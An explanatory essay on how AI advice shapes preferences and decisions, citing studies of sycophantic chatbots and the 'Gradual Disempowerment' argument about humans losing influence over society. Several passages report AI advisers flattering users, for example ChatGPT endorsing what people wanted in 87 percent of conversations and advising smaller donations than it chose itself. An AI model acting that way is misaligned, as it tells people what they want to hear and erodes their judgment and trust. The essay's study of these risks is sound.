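Imagine a violinist deciding whether to leave her orchestra for a job at a bank. She rates each life out of 10 today, and a perfect predictor knows how she would rate both lives ten years after either choice.

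| When she rates the two lives | Orchestra | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 8 | 4 |
| In ten years, if she stays | 7 | 3 |
| In ten years, if she leaves | 5 | 9 |

The violinist should stay if the aim is to satisfy her present preferences, but she should leave if the aim is for her to be as satisfied as possible in ten years, because leaving would lead her to rate her life at 9 instead of 7 by then. An adviser could know every number in the table and still not know which to recommend. Asking her later whether the advice was good wouldn't help, because she will think she chose correctly either way. Advice on a decision like this can't be called "98 percent accurate" until someone specifies whether it should serve her present preferences or her future ones.

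Advice can also change preferences directly. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial in which people thought about their careers by either talking to GPT-4o or writing in a journal. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans. Their lower commitment doesn't show whether the conversation helped them by exposing real doubts about a poor plan or harmed them by weakening a sound one.

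Over time, the changes may affect how people get on with one another. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week study of 1,400 American adults, those who regularly discussed personal problems with a flattering AI came to find dealing with other people harder and less rewarding. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Their views of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it knew anything about them.

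These effects create a problem for any company that trains an adviser to please its users, because the adviser can score well by giving good advice, by agreeing with people or by making them easier to satisfy. In the donation study by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT endorsed what the person wanted to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. People who found their adviser more agreeable also thought it less manipulative. When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged only about £37. It may have been respecting people's own values, or just telling them what they wanted to hear.

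One rule could be to judge advice by the preferences a person had before receiving it. That would stop an adviser from scoring well by lowering someone's standards, but it would also count against a teacher who gets a bored pupil to love mathematics. Another rule is to ask whether the person would approve of the change if she understood how it came about. The pupil probably would, and someone who had lost interest in her friends because a chatbot flattered her probably wouldn't. But the adviser would have to predict what she would think after learning something she doesn't yet know, and that prediction is hard to check. These problems are less serious for advice about infections or debts, where people's aims are clearer and change less.

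### Deferring one decision at a time

Even if advice is usually better than people's own judgment, following it every time could harm society. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question that has a right answer, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of getting it right. The chance of a wrong majority is less than one in a billion, because the errors mostly cancel out. Now suppose they all follow the same adviser, who is right 98 percent of the time. Each person now votes correctly much more often, but the majority is wrong 2 percent of the time. Real voters share many of their mistakes, so the adviser might still improve the result. But the result would no longer depend on what the voters thought, and anyone who could alter the adviser could decide the vote.

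Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over society as a whole in a similarly gradual way, without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function.
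2. AI will increasingly do that work and make those decisions more cheaply or better. Companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't.
3. As society needs people less, it has less reason to serve them. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to give its citizens a say.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others, because companies can use their economic power to influence laws and public opinion.
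5. People could end up unable to change course or even to secure what they need to live.

Most of this argument is about AI replacing workers, but advice matters too. When shoppers let an AI choose their products and managers let it choose staff and suppliers, their decisions depend less on their own judgment. Each of them may be right to accept the help, and anyone who refuses it may do worse than those who accept.

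Gooen acknowledged in 2021 that automation might leave large groups of people less able to make basic decisions, or create a world too complex for society to steer. A reader of *Can/should we automate most human decisions, pre-AGI?* worried that people used to relying on AI would give a later, more dangerous system more opportunities to do harm. Gooen accepted that there might be more opportunities, but doubted that greater trust would be a major factor. He hoped that better decisions would help people plan more safely for advanced AI.

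#### Has delegating to experts worked?

Gooen later responded to fears of losing control by arguing that people have always handed decisions to experts. Few computer users worry about electrical engineering, because they leave it to engineers, and he thinks such delegation has been overwhelmingly positive. He would judge delegation by whether it serves people's interests, not by whether they keep control in some technical sense.

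Engineering is a favourable example, because anyone can tell when a computer stops working. Financial advice is harder to judge and has a weaker record. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that human financial advisers do little to tailor investments to their clients, and that the investors who might gain most from guidance are often the least likely to get or follow it. They also cite a study in which automated investment services improved people's returns for the risk they took, especially for those whose investments had been poorly diversified. So delegation can work in finance, but clients can't assume that expert advice suits them just because they find it hard to check.

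Human experts have also depended on the people they served. A doctor needs patients, an engineer needs customers, and both live in the same society as everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier technology benefited people because most of the economy still relied on human workers, who were also its main customers. If they are right, delegation has worked well partly because of this dependence, which advanced AI could remove.

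For now, companies that sell AI advice need customers, who can leave for a competitor, but this protects people only if they can tell good advice from bad. The man whose adviser is right 66 percent of the time would need years to notice if its accuracy fell to 60 percent. Human experts make different mistakes from one another, whereas a few AI systems may advise hundreds of millions of people. An update to one system could change the advice all its users get on the same day.

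Kulveit and colleagues say it is hard to see how much human participation matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also makes their central claim hard to test. When people's work began to lose its value, they would still have their votes, and could vote to tax AI profits and share out the money. AI advisers might even help them see the need to do so. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from AI would already be using their wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Whether people kept their influence would then depend on how soon they acted.
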